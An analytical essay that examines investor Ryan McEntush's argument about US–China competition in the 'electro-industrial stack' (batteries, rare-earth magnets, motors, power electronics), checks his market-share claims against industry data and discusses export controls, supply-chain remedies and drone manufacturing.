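# Ryan McEntush on US–China competition in batteries, motors and manufacturing

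## Who McEntush is and what he argues

Ryan McEntush is an investing partner on the American Dynamism team at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm. On its page, *America is Building again*, the team describes its mission as backing companies that "support the national interest" in fields such as aerospace, defense and manufacturing. McEntush writes as an investor rather than an engineer. His degree is in economics, and his a16z biography, *Ryan McEntush*, lists an earlier job in sales and operations at a cybersecurity company.

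He writes about the rivalry between the United States and China over the parts that make machines move: batteries, magnets, motors and the electronics that connect them. He sets out most of his view in two essays. *The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World* (August 2025) goes through the technologies one at a time and proposes what the United States should do about each. *Everything is Computer* (January 2026) explains why a company that makes phones can start making cars. His entry in a16z's *Big Ideas 2026*, a collection of predictions by the firm's partners, summarizes the thesis in a few paragraphs. The August essay builds on his earlier writing about mining with his colleague Erin Price-Wright, in *It’s Time to Mine* (2025).

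### The electro-industrial stack

McEntush calls the technologies that let software run physical machines the "electro-industrial stack." Programmers use "stack" for a set of technologies in layers, each built on the one below, and McEntush's stack has five layers.

The bottom layer is minerals and metals, such as lithium, graphite, copper and the rare earths. McEntush cares less about the ore than about the midstream, the refining and processing stages that turn it into battery chemicals, alloys, foils and powders. The next layer is batteries, which store energy. Power electronics are the semiconductor switches and circuits that convert and regulate electricity between the source and the machine. Motors and actuators turn that electricity into movement (an actuator is any device that produces controlled movement, such as the joint of a robot arm). The top layer is compute, the chips and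 software that control what the machine does.

A quadcopter, a small drone with four propellers, uses every layer. The parts are easiest to understand by following the energy through it.

A drone's electric power comes from lithium-ion cells. Inside each cell, lithium ions move through a liquid from one electrode to the other. Electrons cannot cross the liquid, so they flow through the drone's wiring as electric current. A single cell supplies a little under four volts, which is too little to fly on, so the manufacturer connects several into a pack. The energy a pack holds per kilogram limits how long the drone can stay up, and the rate at which the pack can release that energy limits how hard the drone can climb.

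The battery's current flows steadily in one direction, but the motors need current that switches between three sets of coils in a timed sequence. A small circuit called a speed controller, usually one per motor, does the conversion with transistors that turn on and off thousands of times a second. The controller also sets how much power gets through by changing the share of each cycle that the transistors are on. Ordinary silicon transistors are good enough for a small drone. At the higher voltages of cars and grid equipment, manufacturers increasingly use silicon carbide or gallium nitride, "wide-bandgap" materials that switch faster and tolerate more heat.

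The motor has a fixed ring of copper coils and a rotor that carries permanent magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. Current turns a coil into an electromagnet, which pulls on the rotor's magnets. The speed controller powers the coils in turn so that the pull is always slightly ahead of the rotor, which keeps it turning. Strong magnets give more turning force for the same weight, which matters a great deal in a machine that has to lift itself. McEntush also discusses motors that don't use rare earths: induction motors, which are rugged but less efficient; motors with wound coils in place of magnets, which are more complex and run hotter; and motors with cheap ferrite magnets, which perform less well.

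Each motor turns a propeller that pushes air down. The drone has no rudder or flaps, so it steers by changing the propellers' speeds. To slide right, it spins the two left-hand propellers faster, which tilts it. To turn on the spot, it speeds up the pair that spins clockwise and slows the pair that spins the other way, or the reverse. A small computer, the flight controller, reads motion sensors like those that rotate a phone's screen, compares the drone's tilt with the tilt it should have, and sends each speed controller a new instruction. In *The Electric Slide* (2025), the newsletter writer Packy McCormick and Sam D'Amico, founder of the appliance company Impulse Labs, describe how delivery drones held perfect position at a test site because their motors could adjust thrust hundreds of times a second. No human pilot could make these adjustments by hand, and a quadcopter would tip over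 without them. An AI system that picks the drone's route or target relies on this control loop to fly the drone.

These machines became practical because their parts got cheap. McCormick and D'Amico say the price of battery packs has fallen 98.7% since 1991, with similar drops for motors and power electronics. *The coming electro-tech revolution* (2026) quotes the economics blogger Noah Smith, who says electric machines now have the power and portability that once only combustion could offer.

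### Why software prefers electric machines

In an electric motor, turning force follows current almost directly, and transistors set the current. The controller can measure current and rotor position, compare them with the command, and correct the error before the machine noticeably moves. The same transistors can brake the motor or reverse it.

Hydraulic machines have more steps between the command and the movement than electric motors do. A pump forces oil through a valve into a cylinder, and software can set the valve. But oil compresses slightly, leaks past seals and thins as it warms, so the same command can produce different movements on a cold morning and a hot afternoon. In a combustion engine, software sets the air, fuel and spark, but the force doesn't change until the next burn. The force comes in pulses, and the engine can produce it only over a limited range of speeds, which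 is why cars with engines need gearboxes.

The difference is real, but it is one of degree, since computers have managed car engines for decades and also steer the hydraulic control surfaces of airliners. McEntush says it also lets engineers test an electric machine in simulation, update it remotely, and use data from machines in use to improve the next design. He expects AI models to make it quicker to turn a spoken instruction into working control code, which has until now required specialists who know the particular machine.

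McEntush can overstate how far electrification will go. In the January essay, he writes that everything that can go electric will, with rockets the only exception in transport. A month later, he and Price-Wright wrote in *Investing in Chariot Defense* (2026) that diesel and jet fuel will remain foundational for decades, and that engines will increasingly feed electrical systems instead of driving machinery directly. The later view is easier to believe because fuel holds far more energy per kilogram than any battery on the market.

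### The argument

McEntush does not number his premises. Put in order, they are these:

1. Many machines that once had little in common now share the same electric parts.
2. China leads in making most of those parts.
3. That lead gives China leverage over supply, and it carries over to finished machines, weapons included.
4. So a country can lead in software, AI included, and still lose industrial and military power.

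From these he concludes that the United States and its allies must rebuild the production they have lost.

McEntush acknowledges that the first premise is truer of small components than of large assemblies. A battery cell or a diode can go into a laptop or an industrial robot, but the inverter that feeds a car's motor has to be designed for that car. He calls the firms that do this kind of work the "modular middle". A commenter on one of Smith's posts says that most drones run on 12 to 50 volts and electric cars on hundreds, and thinks the jump calls for a different skill set. If that is right, these machines still form a family that shares parts, but a looser one than McEntush implies when he calls an electric car "a smartphone with wheels".

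The second premise is a matter of record, which anyone can check against production data. The argument depends mostly on the third, which contains two claims. The first is that whoever makes the motors can refuse to sell them. The second is that if a country supplies every critical module, "it's not hard for that country to assemble the final product itself". The first claim could be true without the second, since a country might be able to cut off its rivals' supply of magnets and still build mediocre robots. To support the second claim, McEntush relies on companies that moved into new products, such as Xiaomi (phones to cars) and BYD (batteries to cars, buses and ships). He does not say how many companies tried this and failed.

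The fourth premise says only that a country *can* lose this way. McEntush often writes as though it will, unless it changes course.

His remedies differ somewhat between the essays. In August 2025 he wanted government to create demand and lower risk through long-term purchase contracts, price floors, targeted subsidies and faster permits. He also wanted new supply chains with countries such as Japan, Korea, Mexico and Vietnam, because he thinks tariffs and bans by themselves mostly push Chinese production into other countries. In January 2026 he focused more on the missing suppliers in the middle of the supply chain. He wants many suppliers that can take a young company's specification, build a prototype quickly and then produce it in volume, rather than an "American BYD" that makes everything itself.

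### What he grants the other side

McEntush argues that the United States and other Western countries still lead China in some areas. He says the United States has a technical edge in designing wide-bandgap power chips and in knowing how to make them, and that the West leads in chip-design software and in lithography, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Western firms also make the highest-performing versions of some motors, such as servos, which move to an exact position and hold it. In the January essay, he calls American dominance in aerospace clear, because jet engines and gas turbines are extraordinarily hard to build and hard to replace with electric parts.

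McEntush attaches a warning to nearly every concession. China controls most of the gallium that some power chips need, and Wolfspeed, the American pioneer of silicon carbide, was in bankruptcy when he wrote. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. Drone motors still come overwhelmingly from China, whatever the state of servos. Aircraft are using more electronics. These warnings are partly forecasts, and a reader can accept the present facts without accepting his predictions. The concessions on chips matter most for AI, because they leave the West ahead in much of the layer that AI models run on. His remaining claim concerns the other four layers, where the case for Chinese dominance is strong in some and contested in power electronics.

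### The same idea under other names

Several writers were making this case at the same time. McEntush published on August 25, 2025. McCormick and D'Amico published the next day, after a month of work, and noted that his essay had just appeared. They use the term "Electric Stack" and add an argument about why China gives its AI models away. Some weeks later, Smith wrote about what he calls the "Electric Tech Stack" in Noahpinion's *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack*. He quotes McEntush there and credits him with a point Smith had missed, that electric machines work more easily with software. But Smith had also interviewed D'Amico a few months before, when D'Amico was already arguing that a handful of electric technologies now underlie most manufacturing, so it is unclear from the dates who influenced whom.

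The lists differ in a few items. Smith counts batteries, electric motors and power electronics, and treats chips as a need that everyone already recognizes. McCormick and D'Amico add "embedded compute", the cheap processors inside a machine. McEntush adds minerals and the most advanced AI chips. The claim that China leads "the stack" is therefore strongest for Smith's list and weakest for McEntush's.

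The three read and recommend one another, and Smith discloses that he has invested in D'Amico's company, so they are not independent sources.

### His financial interest

McEntush has a stake in the remedies he proposes, because a16z makes money when the companies it funds grow, and the remedies would help many of them. The August essay presents Base Power, which sells battery storage, as a model and calls it "our portfolio company". It also names Anduril and SpaceX among the companies that depend on the stack, and a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* confirms that the firm has invested in both.

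a16z has since invested in two technologies the essay promoted. The essay urged the country to adopt solid-state transformers, which change voltage with software-controlled switches instead of a steel core and coils. Six months later, a16z invested in a company that makes them, as Price-Wright and McEntush announced in *Investing in Heron Power* (2026). The essay also called for a domestic drone motor industry, and in June 2026 a16z led a motor maker's first funding round. In *Investing in Westmag* (2026), Price-Wright and Hsu described a federal ban on foreign-made drones and key parts as a "regulatory tailwind" for the company. In August 2026, a16z announced a $1.1 billion fund for AI hardware, including robotics.

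None of this shows that he is wrong. People tend to invest in line with what they believe, so the investments are as consistent with sincere conviction as with a sales pitch. His financial interest also doesn't change facts such as China's share of the world's magnets. But if he is wrong, that interest makes him more likely to overstate American weakness and to favor remedies that send public money to new companies. Even his warning against subsidies that protect incumbents does little harm to a16z's interests, since the firm mostly funds the challengers.

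The numbers are also worth checking because, according to the legal notice under the August essay, a16z has not independently verified information from third parties, including its own portfolio companies. Some of the figures are visibly weakly sourced. For example, McEntush writes that "by some accounts" BYD supplies more than half of the drones sold by DJI, the Chinese drone maker, but he does not say whose accounts these are.

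## China's lead in batteries, magnets and motors

McEntush's second premise is that China leads in making most of the parts. This is easiest to check for batteries, because he gives numbers for them. He writes that CATL, China's largest battery maker, supplies about 40% of the world's electric-vehicle battery capacity, and BYD about 20%.

The CATL figure holds up, but the BYD figure is too high. SNE Research, a South Korean firm, tracks the batteries in electric and hybrid vehicles worldwide. For 2025, the year McEntush wrote, ChinaEVHome's *Global EV battery installations hit 1,187 GWh in 2025* (2026) reports SNE's market shares as 39.2% for CATL and 55.6% for the two companies together, which leaves BYD with 16.4%. From January to October 2026, CATL had 38.4% and BYD 15.6%, according to the SNE data in 储能世界's *全球EV电池市场* (2026). But smaller Chinese firms have more than made up for BYD's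 lost share, so McEntush's broader point is stronger than when he made it. The seven Chinese companies in the top ten now hold 73.6% of the market, up 3.2 points in a year, while the three big Korean makers have dropped four points to 12.0%.

SNE assigns market share by the company's nationality, so a cell from CATL's plant in Germany counts as Chinese. The location of the factories matters at least as much for leverage over supply. China made over 80% of the world's battery cells in 2025, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026*, the yearly market survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

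McEntush also says the United States will need "hundreds of GWh" of cell capacity a year. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours, enough for about 11,000 to 17,000 electric cars. The country already has that much nameplate capacity, meaning what factories could make if they all ran as designed. The IEA puts the world's nameplate capacity at more than 4,000 GWh at the end of 2025. The American share is 6–7%, or roughly 240 to 280 GWh.

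Actual output is much lower because most plants need more than five years to approach their nameplate capacity. Asian companies also dominate production. Excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, North American firms own over 35% of US capacity, but they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. McEntush calls for "a major Western battery cell manufacturer", and by that measure the United States is still far behind. Demand is also weak. North American vehicles used 96.2 GWh of batteries in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth less than a year earlier, after the federal tax credit for buyers ended.

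### How the expertise moved to China

Most electric-car batteries have one of two kinds of cathode, the electrode that takes in lithium as the battery discharges. One kind contains nickel, usually with manganese and cobalt. The other is lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which is cheaper because it contains no nickel or cobalt. In 2025, LFP packs cost on average over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based packs, although some of that gap comes from grid batteries, which don't have to be light.

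LFP began as an American technology. Jaro (2026), in *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*, traces it from the University of Texas, where researchers developed it in the mid-1990s, to A123 Systems, an MIT start-up. A123 built what was then North America's largest lithium-ion factory with help from a $249 million federal grant. The batteries worked, but too few people were buying electric cars for A123 to reach the volume it needed to lower its costs. It went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought it the next year. China had begun to subsidize electric-car batteries in 2009, so CATL, founded in 2011, had the customers that A123 lacked. By 2017, CATL was the world's largest battery maker.

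Volume matters because engineers learn most of cell manufacturing on the production line. LFP stores less energy per kilogram than nickel chemistries (up to about 205 watt-hours against 265), and Chinese firms worked around this by packing flat, rigid cells directly into the battery pack, without the usual modules. As LFP spreads, companies with that experience gain more of the market. LFP's share of electric-vehicle batteries rose from 52.2% in the first eight months of 2025 to 57.3% in the same months of 2026, according to SNE figures in *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%* (황, 2026). Almost all LFP cathode material is still made in China.

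A drone or a walking robot has to carry its battery, so it benefits more from nickel cells, which Korean and Japanese firms also make well. McEntush's case is therefore slightly weaker for the machines he cares about most. But these machines still depend on China, which also dominates the supply of intermediate chemicals for nickel cathodes and graphite for anodes.

### What Northvolt's collapse shows

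McEntush cites Northvolt as proof that building a Western battery industry is "brutally hard". Northvolt was a Swedish start-up that Europe's carmakers and governments hoped would become a European CATL. It struggled for years to raise output at its first factory, lost a €2 billion order from BMW in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

Newcomers struggle most with yield, the share of cells good enough to sell. McBride reports in *Battery Geopolitics* (2026) that new cell plants scrap roughly 40 to 90% of what they make. A plant that scraps half its cells pays for the materials of two cells for every one it sells, and at 90% scrap it pays for ten. Recycling recovers only part of that cost. According to the IEA, a producer needs an average yield above 90% to compete.

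Battery prices leave most makers other than CATL with thin margins and little room for this kind of waste. Even LG Energy Solution, the largest Korean maker, would have lost about $650 million before interest and taxes in 2024 without American tax credits. CATL, by contrast, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025.

Cell factories outside China can be profitable, even though Northvolt failed. Panasonic's battery business made a 14% margin in 2025, and it supplies over 40% of the batteries in American-made electric cars. But Panasonic has been making batteries for decades. A new entrant has to survive several years of low yields while experienced rivals keep cutting their prices, and few investors will wait that long.

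### Magnets and the midstream

McEntush names rare earths as a dependence but gives no market shares. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of permanent magnets, up from about 50% of magnets in 2005. China's shares of mining and refining were slightly lower in 2025. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives 59% for rare-earth mining and 84% for the refining of magnet rare earths. The IEA attributes the drop in refining to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

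These shares explain why McEntush thinks China's leverage comes from processing rare earths rather than mining them. Several countries have deposits they could mine, but separating the elements is harder because they are chemically so alike. A refinery dissolves the concentrated ore in acid and passes it through a long chain of tanks, where a solvent picks up one element slightly more readily than its neighbor in the periodic table. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal, the metal into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. If nobody outside China can do these steps, a new mine in Australia or Brazil has to sell its output to China.

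The equipment is also hard to get. Only one supplier outside China makes machines for grain boundary diffusion, a process that improves a magnet's performance, and they reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

Rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Carmakers could easily afford to pay more for magnets made outside China, but there are too few to buy, and before 2025 carmakers had little reason to pay extra to get more produced.

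The evidence is weaker for finished motors. McEntush doesn't give China's share of them, even for drone motors. China's share of magnets doesn't establish its share of motors, since a German or Japanese factory can build excellent motors with Chinese magnets. His premise is therefore well supported for magnets but only plausible for motors as a whole.

### Motors without rare earths

Buyers could also avoid rare-earth magnets altogether. The alternatives differ in how the rotor works:

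| Design | How the rotor works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The outer coils create currents in the rotor, which turn it into a magnet | Efficiency, because the currents also heat the rotor |
| Wound field | The motor feeds current to coils on the rotor | Simplicity and easy cooling |
| Switched reluctance | The outer coils pull on a shaped piece of steel | Smooth running, unless the controls are very good |
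| Ferrite magnets | Cheap ceramic magnets replace the rare-earth ones | Turning force for a given size |

McEntush notes that BMW and Renault already sell cars with wound-field motors. Tesla switched from induction to permanent-magnet motors for efficiency, but later signaled that its next design would use no rare earths. A car can tolerate a slightly heavier motor more easily than a drone or a robot arm that has to move the motors in its own joints. McEntush therefore recommends rare-earth-free designs only "where performance allows" and wants the United States to make its own permanent-magnet motors for critical uses.

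### How a market share becomes leverage

A large market share gives a country leverage only if buyers can't go elsewhere quickly and the government can control what its companies sell. *Chained to China*, a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lists conditions that make a buyer vulnerable. They include heavy dependence, a lack of substitutes and alternative suppliers, and long delays before new production can start. Rare-earth magnets meet nearly all of these conditions.

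China usually restricts exports by requiring licenses, which can cut off supply without a ban. An exporter must tell officials who the final customer is and what the goods are for, then wait for an answer. A foreign factory with a few weeks of stock may run out before they decide. The USCC points out that China also learns about foreign supply chains from the applications and can use that information to choose later targets.

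In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. According to Chinese customs data, total magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Carmakers in several countries cut or paused production, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week. China then granted more licenses, and exports recovered over the following months.

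China went much further in October 2025. It added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed the right to require licenses for foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. It also announced controls on some lithium batteries, on cathode and graphite materials, and on the machines and know-how for making batteries. The IEA estimates that the rare-earth rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure includes the cars and other products that need the materials, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

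After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, until November 2026. On November 9, China extended the pause by only two months, to January 10, 2027, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on US-only export curbs on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite now runs to January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 were never part of the truce and still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

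The first half of McEntush's third premise, that whoever makes the parts can withhold them, holds for magnets, because China withheld them and factories stopped. For batteries it is still only an inference, though a reasonable one. China paused the October battery rules within weeks of announcing them, and Korean and Japanese companies could replace some of the lost cells, at least until they ran short of Chinese graphite.

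### Whether the leverage lasts

Export controls also give every buyer a reason to find another supplier. In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands, China informally stopped rare-earth exports to Japan, which was then buying over 90% of its supply from China. In a 2014 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz argued that the market weakened the threat fairly quickly, because smugglers got around the restrictions, mines opened elsewhere, and manufacturers found that they could manage with less.

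Later figures partly support him. Japan spent 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) on mines abroad, stockpiles and substitutes. Its demand for rare earths fell 30% from the 2010 level, and its dependence on China has dropped to 60%.

But Japan took about 15 years to reach 60%, which is still high. Over much the same period, China's share of magnet making rose to 94%, so the warning of 2010 did little to spread production. China also fixed the weaknesses that Gholz described, leaving buyers with fewer ways around its export rules in 2025 than in 2010. According to the USCC, China cut the number of rare-earth producers from more than a hundred to six by 2016, partly to stop smuggling, and later wrote an export-control law that lets it act faster.

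Stockpiles would help most in the short run, and they are cheap. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed magnet materials for all countries outside China would have a net cost of around $200 million. With that stockpile, an interruption like the one in spring 2025 would stop very few factories. A longer cutoff would require new plants, which are slow to build. Even with planned expansions, existing refineries outside China would meet only about 25% of those countries' demand in 2035, and existing magnet factories well under 20%. Further projects could narrow the gap, but some lack funding.

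China also risks weakening its leverage by using it. Dysprosium and terbium now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which hurts buyers but makes building a refinery more attractive. This evidence suggests that the leverage will fade, but probably not before the 2030s, and sooner in refining than in magnets.

### A million drones, a million robots, a million cars

How much dependence on China for batteries matters varies by machine. DJI's Mavic 3, a common camera drone, carries a 77 watt-hour battery. Tesla's 2022 humanoid robot prototype had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack. The average electric car has just under 60 kilowatt-hours in China and 90 in the United States. China made 245.1 GWh of vehicle and storage batteries in October 2026, or about 7.9 GWh a day, according to industry figures in *动力电池10月考* (濮, 2026).

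| Machine | Battery in each | Batteries for a million | Chinese output at the October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 0.077 kWh | 0.077 GWh | 14 minutes |
| Humanoid robot | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 GWh | 7 hours |
| Electric car | 60–90 kWh | 60–90 GWh | 8–11 days |

Real demand could be several times higher, because attack drones often carry bigger packs and operators want spares, but the conclusion would still hold. Even at $200 per kilowatt-hour, a high estimate, batteries for a million humanoids would cost $460 million and those for a million drones about $15 million. A defense ministry could afford to stockpile that many, though it would have to replace them every few years as they age.

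The same arithmetic suggests that demand from drones and robots is too small to sustain an American battery industry. A million of each would use about 1% of the United States' existing nominal cell capacity. Manufacturers raise yields and lower costs through enormous production runs, and only cars and grid storage need batteries on that scale. McBride suggests that defense orders could help support modest plants, which seems right, but those plants would not match CATL's prices. If McEntush wants cheap American cells for robots, he also needs Americans to buy large numbers of electric cars or grid batteries.

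### Rebuilding supply

McEntush's remedies for supply mostly address the risk that a new plant can't sell at a profit. The IEA finds that refining projects outside the dominant country cost between 20% and over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. A long-term purchase contract guarantees such a plant a customer. With a price floor, the government makes up the difference whenever the market price falls below an agreed level, so a surge in cheap Chinese supply can't bankrupt the plant. The IEA, which has no financial stake in start-ups, recommends both tools for small markets like rare earths, provided that governments limit what they might have to pay.

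McEntush wants production in allied countries because he has doubts about tariffs, but for batteries those doubts are only partly right. Chinese producers lost share in only one major market in 2025, the United States, where they now have just over 5%. Tariffs contributed to this, as did tax credits that depended on where the parts came from. But American factories still import most of their battery components, largely from China, and packs cost far more in North America than in China.

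Know-how may be the hardest thing to buy. In a Center on Global Energy Policy podcast, Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology at Stanford, describes "process knowledge" as the part of a technology that nobody can write down because it is in the heads and hands of the people who do the work. China gained much of its process knowledge by welcoming engineers from Apple and Tesla. Wang contrasts this with the 2025 immigration raid on South Korean engineers who were setting up a battery plant in Georgia. McEntush's model for acquiring know-how is the partnership in which Panasonic taught Tesla to make battery cells. McBride would go further and work with Chinese firms on anode materials, where there are few alternatives, but China's controls on battery technology would give Beijing a say in any such deal.

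The Pentagon has already combined several of these remedies in a deal with MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California. In July 2025 the company announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock and guarantee it $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for ten years. The guaranteed price was nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. The Pentagon also promised that, for ten years, every magnet made at a large new plant would have a buyer.

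American refining has grown since then, but MP had already started refining at Mountain Pass in 2023, so not all of that growth is due to the deal. The guaranteed price makes it much less likely that MP will have to shut down when prices fall, as the mine's previous owner did in 2015. The effect on magnets will take longer to judge, because MP didn't plan to start the new plant until 2028.

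## From making electronics to making drones and robots

China has shown that it can withhold magnets. McEntush also claims that a country that makes the parts will go on to make the finished machines, which is harder to prove. He bases this claim on the "modular middle", the firms between the makers of cheap components and the companies that sell finished products.

### What a module maker does

McEntush uses "module" for an integrated subsystem, such as an inverter, a battery pack or a sealed drone motor. Modules consist of what he calls primitives, which are mass-produced parts such as diodes, windings, electrodes and lenses that can go into almost anything. A module maker designs a subsystem from primitives, tests it, and tunes it for a particular product. Final assembly then joins the modules into something a customer can use. A vertically integrated firm such as BYD does much of this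 work itself, so a country can have excellent modules without many independent companies selling them.

His example is the inverter in an electric car, which does the same job as a drone's speed controller at much higher power. Its switches are cheap silicon carbide transistors, but making them last in a car is hard because they carry hundreds of amps and get hot. The chip, the solder and the metal underneath expand by different amounts when heated, so a poorly designed assembly cracks after enough trips.

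Fast switching also causes voltage spikes. When the current in a wire changes suddenly, the wire produces a voltage equal to its inductance times the rate of change. A centimeter of wire has an inductance of roughly 10 nanohenries, so shutting off 500 amps in 50 billionths of a second adds a spike of about 100 volts to the battery's 400 or 800 volts. A few centimeters of careless wiring can destroy the switch. The module maker has to keep those paths short, cool every chip evenly and stop the switching from interfering with the car's other electronics. It then has to prove that the module can withstand years of vibration and cold weather.

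### From phones to weapons

Because consumer brands sell so many units, McEntush argues, they pay for improvements that no defense ministry would fund. A company that saves ten cents on each of 200 million phones gains $20 million, enough to pay a large team of engineers for a year. The same saving on 10,000 military radios is worth $1,000, so nobody looks for it. Consumer brands buy many of their modules from other companies, so much of the skill ends up with those suppliers, who can then use it for cars, drones and weapons.

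McEntush argues that American companies helped build this skill in China. Apple spent billions training Chinese factories and paying for their tools so that its phones would have almost no defects. Tesla agreed in 2018 to build a factory in Shanghai, which opened in about a year and now makes half of Tesla's cars. Tesla's demands pushed Chinese suppliers, including CATL, to improve, and those suppliers could sell what they had learned to Tesla's competitors.

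McEntush oversimplifies where the technology came from. He says that motion sensors built to rotate phone screens now stabilize drones. But carmakers were already using tiny accelerometers to trigger airbags in the 1990s, well before smartphones, and Bosch, a German car-parts supplier, became one of the largest makers of such sensors for phones. These industries do share technology, but the old car industry and Western suppliers were part of that exchange.

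The inverter also shows a limit to the mechanism. A phone factory's experience with circuit boards helps it make inverters, but no phone contains anything like an inverter. A large electronics industry gives a country cheap primitives and many engineers who know how to tune them for a new use.

### The companies he cites

DJI is the best example of McEntush's theory, though he says little about its history. It began in 2006 as a module maker, producing flight controllers for model helicopters. Only later did it sell complete drones and become the world's leading drone company.

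Xiaomi is also a good example, but McEntush makes its move from phones to cars sound easier than it was. Xiaomi delivered its first car only three years after announcing its plan in 2021, but it put about 3,400 engineers and more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) into that model and bought the battery cells from CATL and BYD. Its phone business gave it money, a brand and experience with high-volume electronics. Much of what else it needed came from suppliers who would have sold to any Chinese carmaker.

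BYD took much longer. It started in 1995 with phone batteries, bought a small carmaker in 2003, and sold mostly gasoline cars for more than a decade after that.

McEntush writes that BYD "by some accounts" supplies more than half of DJI's drones. Read literally, this would mean that BYD assembles whole drones to DJI's designs as a contract manufacturer, which is plausible because a BYD subsidiary assembles phones and tablets for other brands. He may instead mean that more than half of DJI's drones contain BYD batteries or other parts, which is a weaker claim. DJI is a private company and does not publish its suppliers' shares, so the number is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that BYD's battery expertise made it good at drones, because a contract assembler can build a product well without being able to design one, and DJI designs its own.

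### Companies that failed

Apple probably knows as much about consumer electronics as any company, and it had trained many of the Chinese suppliers. It worked on a car for about a decade but gave up in 2024 without showing one. Dyson, which designs its own motors, built a working electric car and canceled it in 2019. James Dyson later said it would have had to sell for £150,000 to break even. McEntush lists Sony among the Asian firms that can excel in nearly any kind of electronics, but Sony chose to develop its Afeela car with Honda, which was to build it in Ohio.

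GoPro, the American camera maker, launched a drone in 2016 and had to recall about 2,500 because some lost power in the air. It left the business in 2018, unable to make money against competitors like DJI. Chinese electronics firms also fail at entering new industries. LeEco, which sold phones and televisions and had access to the same suppliers as Xiaomi, ran short of cash in 2016 while trying to develop an electric car.

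McEntush could answer that his claim is about countries. If ten electronics companies try to make cars and eight go bankrupt, the country still has two new carmakers. This answer fits China's record better than the idea that any phone company can make a car. Dyson's case also supports him, because Dyson could make the machine but not cheaply, and McEntush thinks a network of suppliers makes production cheap. But the failures count against his remark that final assembly is "not hard" for a country that has the modules.

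Tesla and SpaceX seem to contradict him for a different reason, because both manufacture on a large scale in the United States. McEntush says they have built "tens of millions of units" there. Tesla had made only about nine million cars worldwide when he wrote, so most of the total would have to be SpaceX's Starlink equipment. He treats the two companies as exceptions that depended on Elon Musk and on foreign suppliers. SpaceX makes its own engines and runs the country's largest circuit-board factory, but it buys power chips from STMicro and modems from Samsung. Tesla learned from Panasonic how to make battery cells.

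That seems fair as a description. It also shows that a company can build advanced machines in a country without a strong modular middle, as long as the company has a lot of capital and can buy from abroad. The missing suppliers raise the cost of entry, which hurts a start-up much more than it hurts Tesla.

### Subsidies, buyers and price wars

China's success has other possible explanations. The government subsidized electric cars and batteries for years, and about half of the new cars sold in China are now plug-in models. A phone company that starts making electric cars there has millions of potential customers, whereas Dyson was planning to sell to a much smaller market. Price wars then forced the surviving companies to cut costs.

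Humanoid robots are going through the same process now. China had more than 140 makers in 2025 (Chan 2026, *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*), and many of that year's orders came from state-owned companies. The government warned of a bubble. Competition is lowering the price of robot hands, but high-precision parts have proved harder to make cheaply (Liao 2026, *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*).

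McEntush could best reply that subsidies and shared parts work together. Subsidies for electric cars paid for battery cell factories, and cheaper cells then helped the makers of drones and scooters, who may have received no subsidy. DJI is useful evidence because it sold most of its drones abroad, to consumers with no reason to favor a Chinese company. It needed cheap parts and nearby suppliers far more than a protected home market.

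For cars, though, demand probably mattered more than shared parts, as A123's bankruptcy suggests. If McEntush is right about how skill accumulates, it does so only where manufacturers get large orders.

### Drones

The dependence on Chinese parts is easiest to see in small drones. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio assembled its drones in California, but it still lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months.

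Ukraine depends on Chinese parts at a much larger scale. In March 2025 a Ukrainian company, Vyriy, delivered a batch of 1,000 attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. Most drone makers were still buying at least some of their motors, battery cells, magnets or electronics from China, and even a motor wound in Ukraine may contain Chinese magnets.

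Ukraine's experience supports McEntush's argument about leverage but not his argument about finished machines. Before 2022 the country had a small drone industry and didn't lead in making any of the parts. It still learned to design drones and assemble millions of them, because it could buy the parts and soldiers could tell the makers within days what had failed. As long as China keeps selling parts, a country can become very good at making drones without making motors. If China stopped, Ukraine's skill in assembly would be worth much less.

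The United States is trying to reduce its own dependence by closing its market. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before it can be sold, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and key foreign parts, including motors and batteries. Models it had already approved stayed legal. A month later it made an exemption, lasting until the start of 2027, for drones on a Pentagon-approved list and products that met the government's "Buy American" standard. That standard requires 65% domestic content by cost, so these products can still contain some foreign parts.

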